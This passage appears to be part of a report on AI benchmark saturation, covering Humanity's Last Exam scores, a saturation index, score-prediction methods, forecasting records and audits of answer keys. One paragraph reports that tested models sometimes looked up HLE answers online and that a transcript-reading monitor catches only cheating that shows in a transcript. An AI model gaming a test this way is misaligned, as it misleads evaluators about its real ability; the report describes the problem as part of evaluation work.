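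Filtering out questions that current models can solve lowers those models' scores, whatever their ability. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of solving each of the 500 easier ones and a 5% chance of solving each of the 500 harder ones. It would score 47.5% on the whole pool. If the organisers keep only the questions the model fails on its first try, about 50 easier questions and 475 harder ones remain. On a second try the model gets about 69 of these 525 right, or 13%. Its score has fallen by more than two-thirds, though the model hasn't changed. The score falls further if the organisers keep only questions that several models all fail.

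On the final set of 2,500 questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. "Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges that the scores were low partly by design. It attributes the models' correct answers to randomness in their output, and warns that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress. GPQA Diamond doesn't have this problem because its questions were filtered by how humans answered them, so GPT-4's 39% on that test is a more natural starting point than GPT-4o's 2.7%.

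The filter also distorts the early rise in HLE scores. The questions are in HLE because particular models from 2024 got them wrong, sometimes by bad luck. A later model with different gaps in its knowledge will get some of them right even if it's no better overall. Some of the early rise must come from this effect, though we can't tell how much from the scores alone. The effect can't explain most of the later rise, because models now answer more than half of the questions correctly.

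### HLE scores with and without tools

Developers now often report two HLE scores, one for the model working alone and one for the model with tools, usually web search and code execution. In the table, the scores up to GPT-5 come from HLE's makers and the last two from OpenAI's announcement. A dash means the row's source gives only the other score.

| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
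| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.7% | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21.6% | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 53.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 65.0% |

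Tools add about eight points for the two Claude models that have scores both with and without them, and 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*, and those for DeepSeek's model from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. DeepSeek V4 Pro is seven points behind Opus 4.8 without tools but two points ahead with them. The two developers may have supplied different tools, so it isn't clear which model uses tools better.

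A model with web access might also find the answers to HLE online. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, the company blocked known sites that discuss the test. It then had another model read the transcripts and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had looked it up in such a source. After improving this check, Anthropic (2026) found three more cases among Opus 4.6's answers to the 2,500 questions and lowered its score from 53.1% to 53.0%. This kind of check finds only cheating that shows up in a transcript.

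Lists that don't separate runs with tools from runs without them give a false picture of progress. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from There's AI For That, lists both Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 at 44.4%, which suggests no improvement in seven months. Grok 4 Heavy almost certainly used tools, because GPT-5 scored only 25.3% without them a month later. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that people also confuse scores on the full set with scores on the questions without images.

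The grading can change even when the questions stay the same. Grading HLE's written answers requires a model to judge, for example, whether a fraction and a decimal are equal. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with a newer model. Most models' scores changed by less than a point on the overall index, where HLE is one of several tests. Under Terminal-Bench's scheme from the first section, this would count as a minor change.

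The most recent scores without tools are around 55%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in August 2026, using the 2,158 questions without images and the same fallback to Opus 4.8. The top score on the Scale Labs page is 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. With 2,500 questions, HLE has a much smaller margin of error than GPQA Diamond would at the same score, so it can still show that the leading model is ahead of the next, at 46.5%. The models from second to sixth place are too close to rank, and Scale Labs counts them all as second.

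HLE also distinguishes such models by calibration, using the confidence they report for each answer. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The second- and third-placed models on the Scale Labs page score 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The second-placed model's reported confidence matches its accuracy much more closely, which could matter more to a user than a few extra correct answers.

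The best score with tools has barely moved since April 2026, when Mythos Preview got 64.7%. Only selected organisations could use that model. Among publicly available models, scores rose from Opus 4.8's 57.9% in May to Fable 5.1's 65.0% in September. If scores stay in the mid-60s, models may be stuck on the remaining questions, or the answer key may be wrong for many of them. Auditors have found enough errors in HLE to make the second explanation plausible. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, in place of the original.

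### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is and what delays it. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and up-to-date results. They then added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

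They count a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that anyone has observed. To put a number on this, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, as fractions, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

The saturation index is then exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the top five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, and anything below 0.3 low or very low. The 29 highly saturated benchmarks mentioned in the first section are those at 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

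The result depends heavily on m, the term for test size. In the usual standard error formula, m is the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

On GPQA Diamond, the first and fifth scores on Vals AI's list are about 95.5% and 94.0%. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats this 198-question test as if it had about 14. The standard error of the gap is then 8.4 points, R is 0.18 and the index is 0.97, which is very high. With all 198 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, R is 0.67 and the index is 0.64, which is moderate. The top five models are statistically indistinguishable either way, since R would have to be about 2 for the gap to be significant.

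The discount matters more for a larger test. Suppose the first and fifth models score 92% and 90% on a benchmark the size of MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. The ordinary standard error of that gap is a third of a point, so the two-point difference is far too large to be luck, and the full-size index is practically zero. The discounted index is 0.75, which would count the benchmark as highly saturated. The same thing happens with real scores on HLE, where the first and fifth models on the Scale Labs page are ten points apart. The full-size index is again close to zero, but the discounted index is 0.34, or moderate.

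The discount has some justification, because the scores on a public leaderboard often come from different harnesses, which adds uncertainty that the ordinary formula leaves out. But there is no particular reason for that uncertainty to scale with the square root of the number of questions.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices affected the results. With the full test size, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed in either case, with correlations of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated. The count of 29 is much less reliable, and it would be lower with the full test size because a larger m lowers the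 index whenever there is any gap.

#### What makes a benchmark last

Akhtar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the properties together. Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so.

The effect of size is partly built into the index. With the same scores, a test with more questions has a smaller standard error, and therefore a larger R and a lower index. So the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master a large benchmark than a small one. Making tests larger is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

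Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A share of 54.5% could be 6 benchmarks out of 11 or 12 out of 22, so two or three different results could have erased the gap. However, the sample may understate the effect of age. The researchers required up-to-date results, and people tend to stop running a test once it's saturated, so some of the oldest and most saturated tests were probably left out.

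Keeping test sets private made no measurable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on it. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. It's also not obvious that secrecy should prevent saturation. It stops models from memorising the answers, but a model that has become good enough will get close to 100% on a secret test too.

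Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, although the researchers caution that age still complicates this comparison. The categories differed a lot in age, and crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be the oldest. Multilingual benchmarks also appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but mostly because they were on average 16 months newer. Saturation did not clearly differ between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks.

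Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles about abstract patterns, as an expert-made benchmark that had not yet saturated. Their conference slides also use its first version as the example of a test that recovered from stagnation. Expert curation may have delayed saturation of that version, but it didn't prevent it. In OpenAI's table from September 2026, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on it.

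### Getting more out of questions that models already solve

When every leading model answers a question correctly, the score can't distinguish them, but the steps they took might. One model may reach the answer directly while another makes several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs and several other research groups, tests whether such differences can show how capable a model is.

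The researchers recreated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they treated the questions that the previous half-year's three best models had all solved as a saturated benchmark. They then used newer models' transcripts of correct answers to those questions to try to predict the models' ability on the remaining, harder questions. They measured that ability with item response theory. The questions came from existing tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, including GPQA Diamond.

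The best method was to have an AI judge compare two models' transcripts and decide which showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts or having a judge grade each transcript separately, didn't do significantly better than the baseline.

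The baseline is easy to beat, though. All the new models have perfect scores on the saturated questions by construction, so the baseline assigns each of them the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Since new models are usually better than old ones, its estimates will usually be too low. Adding a typical half-year's improvement to that average would probably give better estimates without using any transcripts. The 5.3-fold reduction therefore overstates what the judge gets from the transcripts, though adding a constant improvement wouldn't distinguish the new models from each other.

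The error fell most clearly in coding, from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, from 1.39 to 0.26. It also fell in science and mathematics, but not by a statistically significant amount. This gives less reason to expect an improvement on GPQA Diamond and HLE, which consist mostly of science and mathematics questions.

An evaluator also needs access to the transcripts. Developers of the leading models usually keep their models' reasoning private, and hiding it from the judge made the error three to four times as large in science, coding and cybersecurity. The method still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but the researchers tested these only on coding.

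The judge did worst in early 2025, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and the judge had only older models to compare them with. In mathematics, its squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It placed the reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low on the ability scale. On the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, an error of 2.5 units would turn a 50% chance of solving a problem into a predicted chance of about 8%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, but it was still far higher than for the other models.

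GPQA Diamond was still far from saturated when reasoning models appeared, so ordinary scores on it could show a gain. On Vals AI's list, o1 scored 73%, compared with 54% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

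## Prediction studies: how much of a result is known in advance

The sceptics' claim that new scores are predictable could mean that someone can estimate a model's score on one test from its scores on others, or that someone can forecast what the best model will score a year or more from now. Estimates from other tests are fairly accurate. Forecasts over time have been less accurate, though they have improved since 2021.

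### How much a result can add

How much anyone learns from a result depends on how unsure they were beforehand and on how noisy the test is. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about a model's true score form a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ (tau) points, and the test's own random error has a standard deviation of σ (sigma) points. Running the test then yields, on average,

½ · log₂(1 + τ²/σ²) bits

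Each bit halves the forecaster's standard deviation. Combining the forecast with the measured score reduces that standard deviation from τ to τσ/√(τ² + σ²), which gives the formula for the number of bits.

For GPQA Diamond, σ is about 3.5 points when a model scores around 50%. A forecaster with little idea how good the model is might have a τ of 20 points. Running the test cuts this to about 3.4, a gain of 2.5 bits.

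The calculation gives a very different answer for the first section's example, a model that everyone expects to score between 92% and 95%. If the forecaster is 95% sure of that range, τ is about 0.8 points. At such high scores σ is about 1.8 points, so the result provides only an eighth of a bit of information, and the forecaster's uncertainty falls from 0.8 points to 0.7. The sceptics are right about results like this one, but partly because the test has so few questions. With 2,500 questions, as many as HLE has, σ would be about 0.5 points at the same score, and the same forecaster would learn almost one bit.

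Bits measure uncertainty rather than importance, so a buyer may find a small correction to a coding score more useful than two bits of information about hummingbird anatomy.

### Predicting a score from other scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduces BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks up to May 2026, and found scores for only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs.

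BenchPress converts the percentages to logits and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts each missing cell from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction. The correction uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. BenchPress multiplies the model's first number by the benchmark's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the known scores, so nobody decides what the numbers stand for. If one pair happened to track coding, the correction would raise the predicted coding scores of a model that is better at coding than its average suggests.

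Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because two worked best for recovering scores they had hidden. They also examined smaller blocks of the table in which every model has a score on every benchmark, and found that two factors account for over 90% of the variation among the models. This is weaker evidence than the recovery of hidden scores. One block has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and the scores of six models can vary around their average in only five independent ways, so two factors would account for at least 40% of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

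BenchPress hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. It then searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest and selected GPQA Diamond, HLE, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), ARC-AGI-1 and a model's rating on Codeforces. With these five, the median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which keeps GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro but replaces the others with a coding test and two mathematics tests, had a median error of 4.55 points.

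The figures for the five-benchmark sets make the method look more accurate than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same table they measured the error on, and they warn readers not to expect the same accuracy on new data. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with an error of zero. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so up to a sixth of its errors are zero by definition. If the other errors follow a bell curve, the median error on the scores BenchPress had to predict is about 5 points, not 3.93.

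In a bell curve, half of all errors are smaller than 0.67 standard deviations, so a median error of 3.93 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.8. With τ = 5.8 and σ = 3.5, running the test provides about 1 bit of information. The 5.8 includes the test's own noise, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared their predictions with measured scores. Removing that noise lowers the estimate to 0.7 bits, and leaving out the automatic zeros raises it to about 1.1. One bit is therefore a fair estimate, which means that someone who knows five well-chosen scores can still roughly halve their uncertainty by running a test the size of GPQA Diamond.

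Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 models as if each had just come out, using only scores from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own. The typical error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The known scores again count as zero errors, which lowers the typical error more as their number grows. For a model with 30 scores in all, the median error on the predicted scores alone would be roughly 6.2 points with five known scores and 5.4 with ten, so most of the apparent improvement from five to ten comes from counting more known scores as zero errors.

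Errors of this size limit how useful BenchPress is for choosing between models. It ranked 92% of pairs of models correctly when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 84% of all pairs. The scores of leading models often differ by much less than five points.

Benchmark scores are easier to predict when they differ little between models. This is the main reason scores on a saturated benchmark are very predictable.

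### Why scores rise and fall together

BenchPress works because benchmarks on different subjects rank models in similar ways. Epoch AI measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories, so the subject makes little difference. Similarly, BenchPress's error didn't change significantly when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark in the target's category from their table.

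Benchmarks agree partly because the models they rank were released years apart. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank these two the same way. Rankings can differ more when all the models come from a single year, and the correlations may be lower for the models that people are choosing between.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores in Epoch AI's data, compared with 78 to 90% in Zeng and Papailiopoulos' complete blocks. The share depends on which models and benchmarks are included. A second, much smaller factor is higher for models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it are all Claude models, while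 the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI describes the second factor as only borderline distinguishable from noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos' second factor offers some support for it. Four of the five models at one end are Claude models, GPT-5.4 is among the five at the other end, and competition mathematics is again at the opposite end from Claude. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled gaps in their table with scores from Epoch AI, so the two analyses aren't independent. The analyses also disagree about agents, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos' puts tests of web search by agents at the opposite end from Claude.

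The large general factor has two explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

Claude's profile is weak evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's abilities depend on what its developer trains for. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one ability were enough. This training may still carry over well to other tasks.

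The sceptics' argument is stronger in the deep world, where results on a new kind of test should be about as predictable as results on the old ones. In the contingent world, the pattern would break on a skill that no developer had trained for, and someone would have to test models on that skill to learn how well they perform.

### Guessing a score from a model's name

BenchPress uses only scores, but a language model may also have read about the models whose scores it predicts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's, when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 points when they showed them.

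Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, went further and did not show Claude Opus 5.5 any results from the benchmark it was predicting. They gave it the name of an AI system, its developer, release date and settings, a few sample questions, and some other systems' scores on other benchmarks. Claude then estimated what share of the benchmark's questions the system would get right.

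On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the estimates explained 50 to 89% of the true differences between systems. Shan and colleagues calculate this share as

K = 1 − Var(e) / (r · Var(a))

where a is a system's measured accuracy, e is the error of Claude's estimate after subtracting the average error, and r corrects for the noise that comes from a limited number of questions. Because the formula subtracts the average error, an estimator that put every system exactly 20 points too high would still get a perfect 100%. The share therefore describes how well Claude knew the order and spacing of the systems, not their actual scores.

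The actual scores were harder to predict. Across 400 combinations of a system and a benchmark, Claude's typical error was 13 points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%. On another 277, its typical error was 17 points, compared with 20. Shan and colleagues calculate that a tester could match Claude's accuracy by grading four to eight of the system's answers. Running all of GPQA Diamond would give the tester far more information.

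Claude picked the stronger of two systems almost as often from their names alone (81.7% of the time) as from their full descriptions (82.0%). It was much worse at predicting which questions were hard. On four of five large benchmarks, its predictions explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions.

Some of this may be memory rather than prediction. The seven benchmarks and all the systems tested on them came out before Claude's training data ended in June 2026, so Claude could have read the results. On eight benchmarks released after that, Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only two percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the newer system, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4.1, an older model, beat the same rule by 21 points on systems released before its own cutoff but did 4 points worse on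 later ones.

Accuracy may have declined because the newer systems are harder to tell apart, rather than because of memory. Shan and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical formula to features of the names, such as version numbers and words like "mini" or "pro". The formula didn't use remembered leaderboards, yet its accuracy fell about as much on the newer systems. Published scores on other benchmarks predicted the order of these systems best, getting 83% of pairs right.

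### Models stronger than any seen before

A developer predicting a new frontier model's scores has data only from weaker models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well prediction works in that situation. They compared 11 methods of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. The simplest method takes the model's average on 50 randomly chosen questions. Most of the others use earlier models' full results to improve on that average, for example by learning which questions best indicate the overall score. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models.

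When the earlier models and the new ones came from the same random pool, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the simple average. Zhang and colleagues then trained the methods on only the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The same method's error rose to 12.8 points, while the simple average's was 4.6. Grading 200 questions instead of 50 reduced the method's error only to 11.1 points, but reduced the simple average's to 2.0. The method had learned how weak models' answers relate to their scores, and that relation didn't hold for strong models.

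One method did slightly beat the simple average on the stronger models, with an error of 4.0 points against 4.6. It starts from the model's own average and uses the earlier results only to adjust for an unlucky choice of questions, so misleading earlier results distort its predictions less.

This test is harsher than most real cases, because Zhang and colleagues left a gap between the models they learned from and the ones they tested, while a new frontier model is usually only somewhat better than the last one. But large jumps happen, as with the first reasoning models, which the AI judge in the previous section badly underrated. BenchPress also did worse on the newest third of models when Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted it to the oldest third than when they fitted it to the middle third. Their test of 27 new releases doesn't show whether predictions get worse for much stronger models, since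 a new release isn't necessarily stronger than the models before it.

### Forecasts made years ahead

Predicting what future models will score is harder, because nobody can test them yet. In mid-2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind about progress on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model reached 50%. On MMLU they expected an improvement from 44% to 57%, and the result was 68%.

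Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and the paper that introduced the benchmark had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, so the forecasters weren't unusually pessimistic. One of their forecasts was too high. On a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering, they predicted 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. The size of the miss on MATH was also partly luck, because the 50% result came out on the day the forecast was due.

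*AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a follow-up to the contest, describes how the first results prompted Steinhardt to register forecasts for the following year. These forecasts were much better. Planned Obsolescence reports that the mid-2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

Other forecasters still underestimated progress. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", who have a strong record on questions of all kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened. QuALITY tests reading of long passages, and the last row refers to the gold-medal performance by AI systems in July 2025.

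| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions resolved so far, which also cover subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. That isn't strong evidence that trends would have predicted the AI results. The formula did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow changes, or rare events that didn't happen.

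### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters had more information by the end of 2024, when the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict scores for the end of 2025. It received 421 responses. The outcomes below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench contains tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open.

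| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

All five scores rose, as everyone expected. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, although the RE-Bench result comes from a model tested on only five of the seven problems. The actual gain was about 1.7 times the forecast gain on Cybench, but little more than half of it on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software.

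Some respondents had guessed that developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test, which may help explain the miss on Cybench. The respondents were more optimistic about AI than most people, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated AI companies' revenue, which they forecast less accurately than benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

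A statistical method forecast SWE-bench Verified scores about as accurately as the human forecasters did. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. In tests on past data, the most accurate used a straight line to predict a general capability factor from models' release dates, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that factor. Its typical error on frontier models was 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates. For SWE-bench Verified, they replaced the capability factor with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, because the ratings were publicly available. In February 2025 they forecast that the best agents would score 87% by January 2026. They warned that this might be too low because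 it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer, but it was six points too high.

Humanity's Last Exam said at its launch in January 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year, which was also slightly early. The first scores above 50% in the previous section's table date from February 2026 with tools and April 2026 without. Because "plausibly" isn't a probability, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, but it was much closer than the 2021 forecast for MATH.

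The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which introduces the 2026 survey, describes the 2025 benchmark forecasts as about right overall, but that assessment is too favorable to the Cybench forecast. Early signs suggest that forecasts for 2026 are again too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published soon after the survey that this was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast of METR's time horizon for the whole of 2026 that was made in mid-January and already looked too conservative by early March.

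### How much the predictions leave unknown

The prediction errors in these studies can stand in for τ in the information formula. The table shows how much a forecaster would still learn from a test with a σ of 3.5 points, with the test's own noise removed from the prediction error. The benchmarks in the studies had different amounts of noise, so the figures are only a rough comparison.

| Basis of the prediction | Typical error | Information left |
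|---|---|---|
| A guess of 50% for every system | 20 points | 2.5 bits |
| Claude's estimate, mostly from the name | 17 points | 2.3 bits |
| Survey forecast, a year ahead | 12 points | 1.8 bits |
| Release-date trend, on past data | 8 points | 1.2 bits |
| Half of the model's other scores | 7 points | 1.0 bits |

The survey's error is calculated from only four benchmarks, because RE-Bench scores aren't percentages. Cybench has a large effect on the error, which would be about 8 points without it. Still, the sceptics' claim is roughly 60% true for a model already tested on many other benchmarks, because those scores supply about 1.5 of the original 2.5 bits. The claim is less true of forecasts made a year ahead.

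Defenders of fixed benchmarks can also point out that the best predictions depend on earlier measurements. BenchPress needed 2,604 published scores to start and more scores from each new model. Its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed three-quarters of the available scores on the benchmark they were predicting. A single developer can therefore save money by skipping tests that others still run, but if every developer did so, the predictions would soon be out of date. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept this and say their results show which scores people can infer, not which benchmarks are unnecessary. They note that running a test can also reveal where a model fails.

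Sceptics could reply that this justifies running only a few of the 133 tests. That seems right for a developer who wants a rough picture of a model. It is riskier for one whose model has an unusual mix of strengths, because BenchPress is less accurate for models unlike any in its table.

A badly wrong forecast also makes the result far more informative than the formula's average. An outcome that a forecaster gave probability p yields −log₂(p) bits of information. An outcome given a 90% chance yields 0.15 bits, while the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, yielded 5.4 bits. The average is accurate only if the forecaster's estimate of τ is accurate. In 2021, forecasters thought they knew the next year's MATH score to within several points but were wrong by 37, so they would have greatly underestimated how much they would learn from the result.

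The MATH questions hadn't changed, so an easier test couldn't explain why the forecasts were too low. But the maximum score limits how far a model can exceed a forecast. If forecasters expect 95% on GPQA Diamond, even a model far better than they imagine can beat the forecast by only five percentage points.

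## Question audits: what the last few per cent consist of

A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond loses credit on about ten questions, and errors in the answer key may account for some of them. The score doesn't show how many, so someone has to check the questions.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, give an example from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reverses, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but an automatic grader told to trust the key marked it wrong.

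### How audits work

Auditors usually have experts re-solve questions, compare their answers with the answer key, and classify any faults. The question may lack a figure or have two reasonable readings, the key may be wrong, or the grading rule may reject correct answers. Some auditors also have several models attempt each question, and look closely at those where the models' answers differ from the key.

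Even popular tests contain many errors. Ballon and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in a nontrivial share of MMLU, and a 2022 review that found errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

An audit's fault rate depends heavily on which questions the auditors choose. A random sample gives a fair estimate for the whole test, but the experts spend most of their time on sound questions. Checking only the questions that models fail is quicker, but it overstates the rate. Suppose a share f of the questions is faulty, and a model fails all of these but solves a share c of the sound ones. Faulty questions then make up this share of its failures:

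f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

If 5% of a test's questions are faulty, they make up 10% of the failures of a model that solves half the sound questions. The share rises to 34% for a model that solves 90% of the sound questions, and to 84% for one that solves 99%. So an audit of a very good model's failures could find that most of the failed questions are faulty even when 95% of the test is sound.

Auditing only failures also misses the faults that help models, such as a wrong answer in the key that matches a common mistake.

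### The ceiling of GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid and that at least 90% are valid, according to LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks. Another LabIndex entry lists the resulting score ceiling as about 95%. The 8% and 95% figures are roughly consistent, because if 16 of the 198 questions are invalid, a perfect solver would get the other 182 right, match the answer key on about four of the 16 by luck, and score 94%.

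GPT-6 Astra's best score is 96.3%, or about 191 questions. A score above the ceiling is a warning sign, because a model that reasons correctly should disagree with the answer key where the key is wrong. If 16 questions are invalid, GPT-6 Astra must have matched the key on at least nine of them, which blind guessing would achieve less than 1% of the time. If ten are invalid, it needed only three matches, which blind guessing would achieve nearly half the time.

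The model may have been trained on some of the answers, but it's more likely that the 8% estimate is too high. Epoch AI's wording allows for that, and a good reader can sometimes guess the intended answer to a badly worded question. On Vals AI's list, models from Google, OpenAI and xAI all score between 94.7% and 95.5%. They could all have been trained on the same leaked answers, but a ceiling slightly above 95% would explain these scores just as well.

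### SWE-bench Verified

The 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the project's developers fixed the problem. To pass, its repair must satisfy hidden tests, some of which check whether the problem is gone and others whether everything else still works.

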